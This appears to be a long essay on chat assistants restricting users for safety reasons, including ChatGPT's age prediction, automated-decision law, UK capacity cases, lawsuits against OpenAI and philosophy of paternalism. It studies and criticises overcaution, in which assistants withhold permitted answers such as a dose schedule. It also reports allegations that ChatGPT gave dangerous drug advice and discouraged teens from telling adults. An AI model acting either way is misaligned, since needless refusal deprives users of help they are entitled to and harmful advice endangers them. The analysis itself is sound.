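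If the estimate is under 18, the account moves to ChatGPT for Teens, even if the user has been treated as an adult for months. This version reduces graphic violence, roleplay that is sexual, romantic or violent, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it also avoids romantic language, reminds users to take breaks, and steers users who seem to want a homework shortcut towards working step by step. A nurse who opens an account, uses it after night shifts and asks about her son's biology course could conceivably be mistaken for a sixteen-year-old, and might then be unable to get help with the love scenes in her novel.

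When OpenAI moves a user out of the adult version, she gets an email and a prompt to verify her age, and her account settings show which category applies to her. To appeal, she takes a live selfie or uploads an identity document to Persona, an outside company. In some countries Persona may ask for both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and tells OpenAI only her date of birth or estimated age. If Persona confirms that she is an adult, the restrictions end and OpenAI stops predicting her age.

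In some ways this works better than a court. Nobody has to defend the original estimate, because the user can replace it with stronger evidence, usually in minutes, and the result is final. A disputed finding of incapacity can't be settled as neatly, because no document shows that the woman asking about antidepressants is thinking clearly in the way that one can show a user's age.

The procedure also has weaknesses. When the system is unsure, it treats the user as a minor, so an adult has to prove her age to regain the adult version. The *Mental Capacity Act*, by contrast, presumes that a person has capacity unless it is shown that she lacks it. Some account holders cannot verify their age at all. According to the help page, verification is available to anyone whom an updated prediction has moved out of the adult version, but availability varies in other situations. The page also carried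 a warning that a fault in the mobile apps was showing the option to people who could not use it.

Others object to what users must do to appeal. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported early in 2026 that more than a few adult subscribers had been placed in the teen version. One user threatened to cancel if OpenAI asked for a selfie. An adult who refuses stays restricted, although her refusal is not evidence of her age.

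OpenAI has not published how often it mistakes adults for minors, and the rate cannot be worked out from online complaints. The only error rate to emerge comes from a Wall Street Journal report, relayed by Sherwood News, that the system had made the opposite mistake, classing minors as adults, about 12% of the time.

The missing number, the share of adults misjudged as minors, greatly affects how many people in the teen version are there by mistake. Suppose that 100,000 of a million accounts belong to minors, and that the system catches 88% of them. If it also misjudges 5% of the adults (an invented rate, like the share of minors), it puts 88,000 minors and 45,000 adults in the teen version, so about a third of the people there are adults. At 1%, the misplaced adults fall to 9,000, or about one in eleven. OpenAI could publish the number of adults who appeal successfully, but that would leave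 out those who refused the selfie or never noticed the change.

### Contesting a refusal

Users have no comparable review when a chat assistant decides to restrict its help during a conversation. The woman who did not get the dose schedule can argue with the assistant, reword her question, open a new chat or press a feedback button. Her feedback may influence later models, but nobody writes back to her about her case.

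Arguing with the assistant can help. If she replies that she is seeing her doctor on Friday and wants to understand the options first, it may well give her the full answer within seconds, whereas JW waited two years. But she is appealing to the same model that restricted her, and it cannot check what she adds.

Worse, rewording encourages her to withhold information. She is most likely to get the schedule if she opens a new chat and leaves out that she has been sleeping badly. The appeal then succeeds because the assistant has less information about her, and she loses any useful advice it might have given about her sleep. She may also learn not to mention her mood again. A patient in the Court of Protection gains nothing by hiding her illness, because the judge already has the records.

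Being able to leave partly makes up for the lack of an appeal. A user who gets a partial answer can ask a pharmacist or another company's assistant right away, whereas H.L. could not move himself to a different hospital. This is a good reason not to demand court-like procedures for every partial answer, but it is weaker when someone uses the assistant because she cannot afford a doctor or is afraid to see one.

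A developer could offer something between a feedback button and a tribunal. An assistant that withholds something out of concern for a user could say so and provide a button marked "ask for a review". The request would go to a separate model, along with the user's explanation, with instructions to decide afresh whether the concern justifies the omission. The second model would miss some of the same things as the first, but the review would cost the developer almost nothing. If the company published how often reviews changed the answer, outsiders would have some evidence of how often the assistant wrongly restricts people.

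### Legal rights against automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) seems to fit this situation. It normally bars a company from subjecting someone to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own point of view and contest the decision.

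The EU's Court of Justice read the rule on automated decisions broadly in the SCHUFA case of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant, and a lender had turned the applicant down. The agency said it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a developer could not easily defend a classifier by saying that it only provides input to the model that writes the reply.

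The requirement of a significant effect is harder to meet. The regulation's examples are recruitment without human involvement and automatic refusals of online credit. In their guidance, European data protection authorities consider whether a decision seriously affects someone's circumstances or choices, lasts a long time or excludes them from something. Withholding one dose schedule that a pharmacist would supply probably falls short. Months of restricted answers because of a mistaken safety summary would be a stronger case, though she would struggle to prove it.

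Article 22 can cover an account restriction. In 2024 the Amsterdam District Court applied it to the social network X, whose software had reduced the visibility of an account that Danny Mekić, a researcher, used for his work. A ban from a chat assistant that someone depends on for work would be a similar case, unless a person had genuinely made the decision. Teen settings are a more doubtful case because most adults can remove them quickly, though an adult who cannot verify their age has a stronger argument.

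The UK has loosened its version of Article 22, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced with Articles 22A to 22D from February 2026. Companies may now make most significant decisions automatically, as long as they tell people, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. A decision counts as automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", so it would still count if a reviewer simply approved everything on a screen. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data. A conclusion that someone is suicidal is probably health data, but an estimate of their age is not. These limits also apply only to significant decisions, so a single refusal is no more likely to qualify than before.

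In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, mainly to make automated decisions easier to justify as necessary for a contract. The proposal kept the requirement that a decision have a significant effect, so it would make little difference to refusals by chat assistants.

The EU's Digital Services Act has a complaint procedure much closer to an appeal. When an online platform removes someone's content or suspends their account for breaking the law or the platform's terms, the user has at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and software may not make it alone. The procedure covers only online platforms, meaning services that store people's content and spread it to the public. A service for private conversation does not fit that definition, though a feature for publishing customised chatbots might. A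 wider group of services that store users' content must give reasons for suspending an account, and a chat assistant that saves conversations may well belong to that group.

| Rule | A refused or partial answer | Teen settings for an adult | An account ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 22, GDPR | Probably not, because the effect is too slight | Doubtful, but stronger if the adult cannot verify | Probably, if the user depends on the account and no person decided |
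| Articles 22A to 22D, UK | Probably not, for the same reason | Doubtful | Probably, on the same conditions |
| Duty to give reasons, Digital Services Act | No, because the assistant is not penalising her content | Probably not, for the same reason | Probably, if the service counts as storing users' content |
| Complaint procedure, Digital Services Act | No, because the chat is private | No | Only for features that publish content |

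Less well-known rights may be more useful to the woman with the antidepressants, because they do not depend on a significant effect. In the EU and the UK, she can ask a company to correct inaccurate personal data, which could include a safety summary with a false claim that she planned an overdose. She can also object to some uses of her data, and OpenAI gives an address for objections to age prediction. Since June 2026, UK companies have had to provide a way to complain about their handling of personal data and acknowledge complaints within 30 days.

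Correction works best against plain mistakes, such as a summary recording that a nurse overdosed when her patient did. If the summary is only that the user "seemed hopeless", the company can reply that this was a fair reading of her words, and she would have to show otherwise. If no summary exists and the model gave a cautious answer, she has nothing to correct.

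## Who answers for a wrong finding

Correcting the record helps a person from then on, but it does not make up for the harm already done. If Mrs Kerr was able to decide after all, her surgeon overrode a valid refusal, and no later ruling can undo the operation. But she knows who made the finding, and she can sue. The woman who asked about antidepressants would find it harder to work out who was to blame and what they had done wrong.

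### How the law protects a careful surgeon

Operating on a capable adult who refuses is battery, and keeping her in hospital against her will may be false imprisonment. Someone who lacks capacity cannot give the consent that normally makes care lawful, so staff need another defence every time they wash or dress a resident. The UK Parliament provided one in section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005. It covers anyone who takes reasonable steps, before providing care or treatment, to establish whether the patient lacks capacity, and who reasonably believes that she does and that the act is in her best interests.

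The law then treats the surgeon as if Mrs Kerr had been able to consent and had done so. The UK Parliament's official notes to the Act list what this protects him from, including civil claims for battery, false imprisonment or breach of confidence, and prosecution for assault or theft. The protection against prosecution for theft might matter to a neighbour who takes £20 from a confused man's wallet to buy his groceries. But Mrs Kerr could still sue the surgeon if he operated carelessly, just as a patient who had consented could.

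The protection depends on how the surgeon reached his belief, and he keeps it even if the belief turns out to be wrong. Suppose a third doctor later shows that Mrs Kerr had understood everything and was only teasing the surgeon about the woman in the next bed. The surgeon would still be protected, because he had taken reasonable steps to find out whether she had capacity. If he had only read "dementia" in her notes and operated, he would have lost the protection even if she did lack capacity.

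Everyone else who treats Mrs Kerr also needs a reasonable belief that she lacks capacity. A nurse giving a sedative can normally rely on the surgeon's record, but not if Mrs Kerr has just told the nurse that the artery is her own and that she wants to leave it alone.

When a claim succeeds, the hospital usually pays, so a wrong finding rarely costs a doctor any money. But professional regulators can suspend a doctor, nurse or social worker who ignores the rules on capacity, or take away their right to practise. Patients can also claim against public bodies under the Human Rights Act 1998, normally within a year. Judges award damages only where they think it is not enough to declare that the body acted unlawfully.

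The 2005 Act also made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to ill-treat or wilfully neglect a person who lacks capacity. The offence applies to people who have care of that person, attorneys and deputies. An honest mistake about whether someone can decide is not ill-treatment or wilful neglect.

### What King's College Hospital paid

The High Court's *Esegbona v King's Hospital* (2019) shows what happens when a hospital skips these steps. Christiana Esegbona, 68, went to King's College Hospital in London with shortness of breath in October 2010. She fell into a coma after her blood sugar dropped, and doctors later put a tube into her windpipe to help her breathe. By 11 February 2011 she was telling staff that she wanted to go home, and her family wanted this too. Two of her six children had medical qualifications.

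On 15 February a psychiatrist, Dr Bhavsar, set out what staff would need to do to assess her capacity, but they did not do it. In May he advised them to use her speaking valve, have relatives there to help interpret, and tell her exactly where she might live. Staff did not follow this advice either. A psychiatric assessment in June found that she lacked capacity to decide where to live and what to do about the tube, and recommended a meeting with her family about her best interests.

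By then the discharge coordinator was already looking for a nursing home, and had written in the notes that this should "not be discussed with patient's family". Staff told one daughter about the move the day before, and planned to call security if relatives caused trouble. On 14 June they sent Mrs Esegbona to a home outside London. They did not tell the home that she had pulled out her breathing tube in March, or that she had said she wanted to remove it. Nine days later staff there found her dead, with the tube out.

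The hospital admitted false imprisonment from 1 March but argued that it should pay only a token sum, since she would have had to stay anyway. It relied on *Bostridge v Oxleas NHS Foundation Trust*, a 2015 case about a man whom a hospital had unlawfully detained for 442 days. The Court of Appeal held there that someone who would have been in exactly the same position if the hospital had followed the law normally gets only nominal damages.

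Judge Coe thought Mrs Esegbona's case was different because nobody could say what a proper assessment would have led to. She might have gone home on trial, or moved to a nursing home that understood her needs. Either way, she would have had "a voice" and been less distressed. Coe awarded her estate three sums.

| What the award was for | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| False imprisonment, 119 days at £130 a day | £15,470 |
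| Aggravated damages, for "high-handed" and "oppressive" conduct | £5,000 |
| Her suffering at the end of her life | £3,500 |
| Total | £23,970 |

Coe found that Mrs Esegbona would probably not have pulled the tube out, or died as she did, if the hospital had passed on what it knew. The award for this was small because she died quickly.

Nobody proved that Mrs Esegbona had capacity, and Coe thought it fluctuated. The hospital was liable because it kept her on the ward without properly finding out whether she had capacity, and without following the procedure for confining someone who cannot consent to it.

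Judgments like this seem to be rare. Weightmans' *Trust fined for false imprisonment of patient* describes this one as the first High Court finding that a hospital trust had falsely imprisoned a patient by failing to follow the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, which had then been in force for nearly ten years. Hospitals may have settled other claims privately, so we can't tell from this how often patients are compensated. If one wrongly confined patient in a thousand sued and won the same amount, the hospital would expect to pay about £24 per wrongly confined patient. A second opinion cost £400 in the earlier example, so a hospital that considered only damages would not pay for one.

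### Liability for either mistake

A clear case of overriding a capable refusal dates from 2002, before the Act. A woman known as Ms B, who was paralysed from the neck down, wanted her doctors to switch off her ventilator. They were unwilling, and there was a long dispute about her capacity. The judge, Butler-Sloss, visited her in hospital, found that she had capacity and ruled that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully. Ms B was awarded £100 in damages and was then free to have the ventilator switched off.

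Accepting a refusal can also be a mistake. *Arskaya v. Ukraine*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2013, concerned S., a 42-year-old man who entered a tuberculosis clinic in Simferopol in March 2001. He refused an examination of his airways, then surgery, and then penicillin injections. He was also hallucinating and aggressive. A psychiatrist diagnosed a paranoid disorder on 30 March but made no finding about whether S. could decide on his treatment, and S. died four days later.

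His mother, Lyubov Arskaya, spent years trying to find out who was responsible. Prosecutors closed the case several times, mostly on the ground that her son had refused treatment, and their superiors kept reopening it. Experts did not consider his capacity until 2007. Working from the papers, they concluded that he had understood the consequences of what he was doing.

The European judges held that someone should have established whether S. had capacity while he was alive, before the doctors relied on his refusals. They did not decide whether these experts were right. The doctors had taken the refusals "at face value", although S. had objected in his diary to surgery on his "recovering body" and so may not have known how ill he was. The judges found that Ukraine had breached its duty to protect life, partly because it lacked adequate rules for establishing a patient's capacity promptly and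 fairly, and ordered it to pay S.'s mother €10,000.

This is nearly the reverse of H.L.'s case. Neither ruling depended on the doctors being wrong, and in both the state was at fault for lacking the necessary rules. *Arskaya* therefore does not show that a doctor is personally liable for accepting an invalid refusal. The clinic reprimanded three doctors, but for assessing and treating S. badly in his first days there.

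In England a claim against the hospital would normally be for negligence. Mrs Kerr's daughter would have to show that no responsible surgeon would have sent her mother home without looking into the remark about the scan, and that looking into it would have led to treatment that saved her. The second part is often harder to prove. For example, if S. had capacity, a proper assessment would only have confirmed his right to refuse.

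So the surgeon has legal reasons to worry about both mistakes, and the same steps help protect him against either claim. If he assesses Mrs Kerr properly and records why he thinks she can decide, he is well placed to defend sending her home. A death usually attracts more attention than an unwanted operation, so the pressures are not quite equal, but neither choice is safe for him unless he finds out whether she can decide.

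### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Nobody can sue a chat assistant or take away its licence. The people who wrote its training guides and set its classifier's threshold never met the user, who would not know their names, so in practice a user who sues over a wrong finding sues the company behind the assistant.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide with him over a long period and given him practical help. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the parents' lawsuit at length.

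Many more people have sued since then. The parents of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who died in 2025, allege that ChatGPT told him he could safely combine kratom, a herbal drug, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University sued in May 2026 over ChatGPT's responses to the gunman. Fortune (2026) reported that a Canadian mother sued in June over her daughter's suicide, and that state attorneys general were jointly investigating OpenAI.

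State governments have also sued. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's suit against Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, as the first by a state over a chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count five private suits filed in the same two days. Four are by or for individuals who say OpenAI's products harmed them, and the fifth concerns children's data. The group behind those four had already helped bring a dozen others.

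These are allegations, and the plaintiffs do not all want the same thing from ChatGPT.

| Who sued | What went wrong, in their account | What they say should happen, or should have happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam Raine's parents, August 2025 | ChatGPT kept discussing suicide with a boy in obvious distress | It should end conversations about methods, refuse to discuss them, and alert parents |
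| Sam Nelson's parents, 2026 | It told him a dangerous combination of drugs was safe | It should have warned him that the combination could kill |
| Florida, June 2026 | OpenAI released an unsafe product and advertised it as safe | OpenAI should have tested it properly, warned users and chosen a safer design |
| Eight states, October 2026 | ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide, while OpenAI called it safe | OpenAI should change how ChatGPT works and strengthen its protections |

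Florida comes closest to holding a named person responsible. It is also suing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, alleging that he chose which features to release and pushed GPT-4o out without enough safety review. Those allegations concern a product used by hundreds of millions of people, whereas Mrs Kerr's surgeon answers for what he decided about one woman after speaking to her. Altman presumably knew nothing about Adam Raine's conversations while they were happening.

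Florida's claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and misleading advertising. Each wilful breach of its consumer law carries a penalty of up to $10,000. State prosecutors have also opened a criminal investigation, which the Florida Attorney General says followed a review of the gunman's chats. The eight states rely mainly on their own consumer protection laws. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of their demands go well beyond ChatGPT and would restrict work on self-improving AI models until developers can show that the models share human values.

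Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling parents, friends or the authorities what they had told the chatbot, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). OpenAI replied that it already has protections for children and wants industry-wide AI rules.

### Laws on companion chatbots and AI therapy

A company can also break the law before anyone is hurt. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs by responding in a human-like way. An operator must have a published procedure for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break every three hours.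 People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, but not how many of those users were in no danger. A company that wants to prevent all content about suicide might even refuse to help a novelist, or a widow trying to understand her husband's death.

Illinois took a different approach in August 2025, with a law that reserves therapy for licensed professionals. A therapist may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, with the client's written consent, for some work on records. The AI may not itself make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law keeps a named, licensed person responsible for the client. It applies whether or not the client is vulnerable, so no one has to judge the client's state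 of mind.

Answering a general question about reducing an antidepressant is probably not therapy under the Illinois law. But if the woman then describes her mood and the assistant suggests ways to cope with it, it is less clear whether that is therapy. A company that wants to avoid the fine can have the assistant refer her to a professional earlier than the law requires.

### The pressure to restrict

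These cases and laws support the idea that legal pressure falls mainly on failures to restrict, but only after we separate demands for restriction from other demands. Sam Nelson's parents wanted ChatGPT to give their son an accurate warning, which would have meant telling him more. A company can stop encouraging delusions, or stop advertising a product as safer than it is, without withholding anything useful. Claims about children's data concern how much the company collects. The more general complaint is that OpenAI failed to protect people, and restriction is only one way to protect them.

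Training a model to talk well with someone who is suicidal takes clinicians, testing and time, and the model may still get it wrong. Refusing and giving a phone number is cheaper and easier to defend in court. Adam Raine's parents asked for conversations to be ended automatically, which would be easy to check but could also cut off an adult who had just told someone for the first time that he was thinking of suicide.

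A simple model shows how lopsided the incentive can be. Let p be the chance that a user is in danger, F what the company expects to lose by failing to restrict someone who is, and W what it expects to lose by restricting someone who is not. A company that cared only about its own losses would restrict the user whenever

p > W / (F + W)

If F is £100,000, after allowing for the many families who never sue, and W is £1 in lost custom (both figures are invented), the company would restrict anyone with more than about a one in 100,000 chance of being in danger. If W were £100, the threshold would rise to about one in 1,000. The illustrative classifier's flags were right about 12% of the time, so the company would keep acting on them unless W exceeded about £13,600.

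Real companies also care about their users and their reputations, and restricted users can take their money elsewhere. Restricting someone may not keep the company out of court, although the model assumes it does. If the woman became seriously ill after stopping her tablets suddenly because the assistant had left out how to reduce the dose, her lawyers could call that omission a failure to protect her.

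She might have a stronger claim if the assistant had given her a vague answer than if it had refused. English law seldom makes anyone liable for failing to help a stranger, but if the answer was confident and incomplete, she could argue that she relied on it and that it misled her. That gives a cautious company some reason to have the assistant say when it is leaving something out, but also a reason to have it refuse altogether.

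Discrimination law could penalise a wrongful restriction more directly. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 forbids service providers to treat a disabled person unfavourably because of something arising from the disability, unless they can show that the treatment is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Depression can count as a disability if it has a substantial effect on daily life and lasts at least a year. If the assistant withheld the dose schedule because of the woman's low mood, she could argue that the company had breached the Act. The company would probably reply that it was trying to prevent an overdose, and a court would have to decide whether leaving out the schedule was a proportionate way to do that. The company could not easily claim that it didn't know she might be depressed, since it had restricted her for that reason.

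Users whose service was restricted could also bring claims under the consumer laws behind the state suits. The attorneys general argue that OpenAI misled customers by promising more safety than ChatGPT delivered. A subscriber could argue that a company misled her if it sold her access to a particular model and then quietly gave her another, or sold her a full service and secretly withheld part of it. This argument would be weaker if the company's terms mention such restrictions, and it would not help someone whom the assistant had openly refused.

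Even with a good legal argument, she would have little to gain. Mrs Esegbona's estate received £130 for each day of unlawful confinement, and the woman has lost one answer, which she could have got from a pharmacist the next morning. Usually the only harm she could show a lawyer would be some worry and a wasted evening. So even if assistants wrongly restricted thousands of people for every one they failed to protect, most lawsuits would still come from families like Adam Raine's, who lost their son.

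## Whether an assistant's restricting judgment can claim authority

A company that wrongly restricts a user will seldom be held liable, but it may still have had no right to restrict her. Mrs Kerr's surgeon could point to an Act of Parliament, his role in her care and the steps he took before operating. The assistant that left out the dose schedule had none of these. Philosophers have long argued about what entitles doctors, governments and friends to decide for other people, and their arguments lead to quite different conclusions about chat assistants.

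### Knowing better

Suppose the assistant was right that the woman was in danger and that the schedule would have harmed her. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, gives a reason to think that the assistant still would not be entitled to decide for her. Writing about government, he accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them, but he denies that this gives those people a right to rule. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" He calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. Doctors are one of his examples. It makes sense to defer to their medical knowledge, but their right to do anything to us comes mainly from our consent.

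*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) points out that other democrats resist rule by experts either by denying that political questions have true answers or by denying that only a few people know them. Estlund relies on neither denial, which makes his argument useful here, because the danger of an overdose is a matter of fact and an assistant may well know more pharmacology than the user.

He argues that knowledge does not bring authority with it because the people subject to a decision may not accept that the decider knows better. He discounts objections from people who are "crazy or vicious", but he thinks an objection can count even if it is mistaken. In an exchange published by Cato Unbound (2006), he wrote that citizens could reasonably doubt that giving extra votes to college graduates or economists would improve decisions, whether or not the doubt was correct.

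The woman has ordinary reasons to doubt the assistant. It has read only a few lines about her, and its developer has not published how often it misjudges people like her. The company cannot answer that her objections don't count because she is in a crisis, since whether she is in one is the point in dispute. If the assistant dismissed her objection by assuming that she was, she would be in the same position as Pavel Shtukaturov, whom a Russian court would not hear because of the very finding he wanted to challenge.

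The economist Bryan Caplan objected to this argument in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), replying that "because I know best" seems a much better reason than "because there are more of us". His objection has some force for elections, where somebody has to decide for everyone. But the woman can decide about her own tablets, so nobody else needs to decide for her, however well informed they are.

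The philosopher Seana Shiffrin explains what is wrong with filling it anyway. On her definition, a person acts paternalistically if she substitutes her own judgment for someone else's, on a matter that is legitimately that person's to control, because she thinks her own judgment is or probably is superior. Spector (2006) quotes the definition in full in *A Contractarian Approach to Unconscionability*. It covers omissions, and Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, gives the simplest example, withholding information from people for their own benefit. The missing dose schedule closely fits this example.

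Shiffrin's definition depends on why someone acts, and it is unclear whether a language model has reasons in that sense. The company that trained the model does, and wrote the guides that treat certain remarks as signs of danger. Cornell's *A Third Theory of Paternalism* would avoid this difficulty, because it holds that a paternalistic act is wrong for expressing that the other person cannot judge well for herself. This explains why being referred to a crisis line can sting even though it takes nothing away. It explains less about an omission the user never notices.

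In *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, Fox (2019) argues that paternalism is less insulting when it comes from genuine care, and that such care partly excuses people who interfere by mistake. A company that restricts the woman mainly to avoid a lawsuit could not use that excuse.

Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to weigh a person's welfare against their autonomy. In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll (2012) describes a doctor who does something similar. Her patient Bob has had a stroke and refuses a feeding tube, though he understands that he needs it to survive. The doctor takes his refusal very seriously, but decides that other considerations outweigh it and operates. Groll regards this as a clear case of paternalism. He argues that a competent person's will should normally settle such a question, whereas the wishes of someone who lacks capacity are one consideration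 among several. Jackson weighed Mr B's wishes against the benefits of surgery only because Mr B lacked capacity. An assistant that weighs every user's wishes in this way does so without first establishing that the user lacks capacity.

However, acting without authority is not always wrong. Cholbi thinks paternalism counts against an act but does not necessarily rule it out, depending on how much good the act does and how it interferes with the person's reasoning. Fox thinks it may be right to lock away a friend's brandy and firearms if he is feeling particularly low. A stranger needs no authority to pull someone out of the path of a bus, but he has to let go once she tells him that she had seen it, and he cannot force her to go home for her safety. The same defence can be made for an assistant that withholds a method of suicide from someone who has just described a plan. The defence weakens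 as the danger becomes less immediate, and two remarks about sleep and effort do not establish an immediate danger.

### Withholding one's own help

A company could argue that its assistant needed no authority because it only withheld something, whereas Bob's doctor put a tube into him. In medicine, a capable patient may refuse any treatment, but she cannot make a surgeon perform an operation that he thinks is wrong for her. Similarly, a bookshop can decline to stock a book without claiming any power over its customers, who are free to try another shop.

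Shiffrin's own example is good support for this view. According to Spector, she thinks she could refuse to buy cigarettes for a smoker without being paternalistic if her reason was that she should not contribute to his addiction or illness. She would be controlling only her own conduct, so it would make no difference if somebody else then bought him more cigarettes, or worse ones.

A company may feel the same about helping someone towards an overdose. But if it relies on this defence, it cannot also say that it is keeping the woman safe, because the defence holds even if the refusal leaves her worse off. The defence also covers little more than an open refusal. Shiffrin was explaining why courts may refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts, and Spector objects that her argument does not explain why a court may rewrite one. An assistant is closer to rewriting when it swaps a dose schedule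 for a vaguer answer, or passes the conversation to a model the user did not choose.

Groll uses another case to test whether you can wrong someone by withholding what you own. Fatima is losing her hearing because she loves loud concerts and ignores her doctors' advice to wear earplugs. She can get to tonight's concert only in her friend Rob's car, and she would take it without permission, so he hides his keys. Groll thinks Rob wrongs her because he acts primarily for her good, and that he would not have wronged her in this way if he had only wanted to save petrol. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, prefers the explanation that Rob takes over a choice that belongs to Fatima, but leaves open whether adults have a right against this.

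Plenty of people will side with Rob, since it is his car. They might feel differently if he told Fatima that the car was at the garage.

The freedom to look elsewhere also depends on how many alternatives there are and how much they differ. Suppose the woman can try three assistants, each of which withholds the schedule in 30% of conversations like hers. All three will turn her away less than 3% of the time if they decide independently, but that could rise to nearly 30% if they have learned the same cautious habits. Models from different developers tend to make similar mistakes, so having several competitors protects her less than it seems to. Someone whose only pharmacist is her aunt has fewer alternatives still.

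Keeping a restriction secret also stops people from using the alternatives they have. In Groll's example, Sabina pays off her friend Ernest's debts without telling him. Ernest has never considered the possibility, so she is not acting against any wish he has formed, but Groll still thinks she is being paternalistic. The woman who was given a vague answer is in Ernest's position. She could visit a pharmacist, but does not know that she has a reason to.

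An alert to a parent passes on something the child said, possibly to the person the child least wanted to know it. A safety summary changes the answers to the user's later questions. Actions like these are not refusals of help, so a company needs some justification for them other than "we only declined to help."

The philosopher Seth Lazar raises a broader difficulty about the systems through which people now find information and reach one another, such as search engines, social media and generative AI. In his view, whoever controls these systems has power over other people's lives, and justifying that power takes more than good purposes. He thinks it also matters how they use it and whether they are the right people to hold it. One company's training guide can determine what hundreds of millions of people learn about antidepressants, far more than the few customers affected by a bookseller's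 taste.

### Serving the user's own reasons

We often follow instructions because we expect to do better that way. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, defends an account of authority built on this idea, which he calls the service conception. Suppose a pharmacist tells the woman not to stop her tablets suddenly. The pharmacist has authority over her on this point if two conditions hold:

- she would act better, judged by the reasons that already apply to her, if she tried to follow the instruction than if she worked the matter out alone
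- the matter is one where it is more important to get the answer right than to decide for oneself

If both hold, the instruction replaces her own weighing of those reasons, rather than becoming one more reason to weigh.

Raz's account suits a chat assistant better than most accounts of authority do, because it does not require a statute, an office or anyone's consent. An assistant that told the woman to see her doctor before changing her dose might meet both conditions. But leaving out the schedule could not give it authority in this sense, because the omission gives her no instruction to follow. On this account, any right an assistant earned to tell her what to do would not include a right to decide what she may know.

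Even for advice, the first condition needs evidence. A developer would have to compare people who followed the assistant with people who decided for themselves. Suppose 5% of the people deciding for themselves became ill within a month, and following the advice reduced this to 4% (invented figures). A trial would need about 6,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit that many volunteers. The results OpenAI published in October 2025 measured whether replies met the company's own standards, not what happened to users afterwards.

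Even a successful trial would show only the average effect on users. The same improvement of one percentage point could come from advice that spared three people in a hundred and made two others ill. The woman might be one of the two, perhaps because her doctor has already told her to come off the tablets and delay would harm her. She knows what her doctor told her, but the trial's average doesn't take it into account.

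Raz accepts that people must be able to know whether an authority over them is legitimate. The woman cannot run a trial, but she hasn't tested her pharmacist either. She relies on the pharmacist's licence and on a regulator who can revoke it. Independent evaluators could give users of chat assistants similar assurance, provided they tested for wrongful restriction as well as missed danger.

The second condition may be harder to meet. Under English law, a capable adult can refuse a medicine for a bad reason or for no reason, so people are entitled to get this decision wrong. They would still have that right even if an assistant were very reliable about antidepressants.

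*The Role of Authority* rejects a deeper assumption, that being able to do an authority's job is enough to make someone an authority. A stranger might manage the woman's savings much better than she does, but that gives him no right to her bank card. *Against Deference to Authority* accepts Raz's goal of helping people do better, but argues that they are more likely to do so with a habit of obeying the state that they can break when they see good reason to. For the woman, the equivalent would be the full schedule with a firm warning, which she would normally heed but could set aside because of what her doctor had said.

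### Authority in proportion to safeguards

Estlund argues that a decision can bind people even when it is wrong. For example, a jailer has to keep a convicted person locked up even if the jury made a mistake. The verdict has moral force because it came from a procedure that includes evidence, cross-examination and collective discussion, and that tends to reach the right answer. A coin toss would be perfectly fair, but its result would give the jailer no reason to act on it. If authority works like this, an assistant might gain limited authority as its developer adds safeguards, and more serious restrictions would need more safeguards.

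The *Mathews* factors help to work out how many. Imagine a trained person who checks each flag before the assistant acts on it, at a cost of about £2. Suppose this reduces the share of wrong flags from 88%, as in the earlier example, to 20%. The check is then worth 68% of whatever a mistake costs the user:

- about 3p for an unnecessary crisis line, if reading it costs 5p of someone's time
- 34p for a withheld answer, if the average user loses 50p worth of time and trouble
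- nearly £14 for months in teen settings, if that costs an adult £20
- £340 for an alert to a parent or friend, if a mistaken one does £500 worth of harm

These prices are invented, and the systems would have different error rates, but the order is probably right. A human check before acting is easily worth having for alerts, and probably for teen settings. For refusals and crisis lines, the company should look for a cheaper safeguard.

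The table sets out a plausible set of safeguards for each action.

| Action | Notice and reasons | Review | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis line | The message gives notice by itself; a few words can explain it | None beyond a button to dismiss it | The current conversation |
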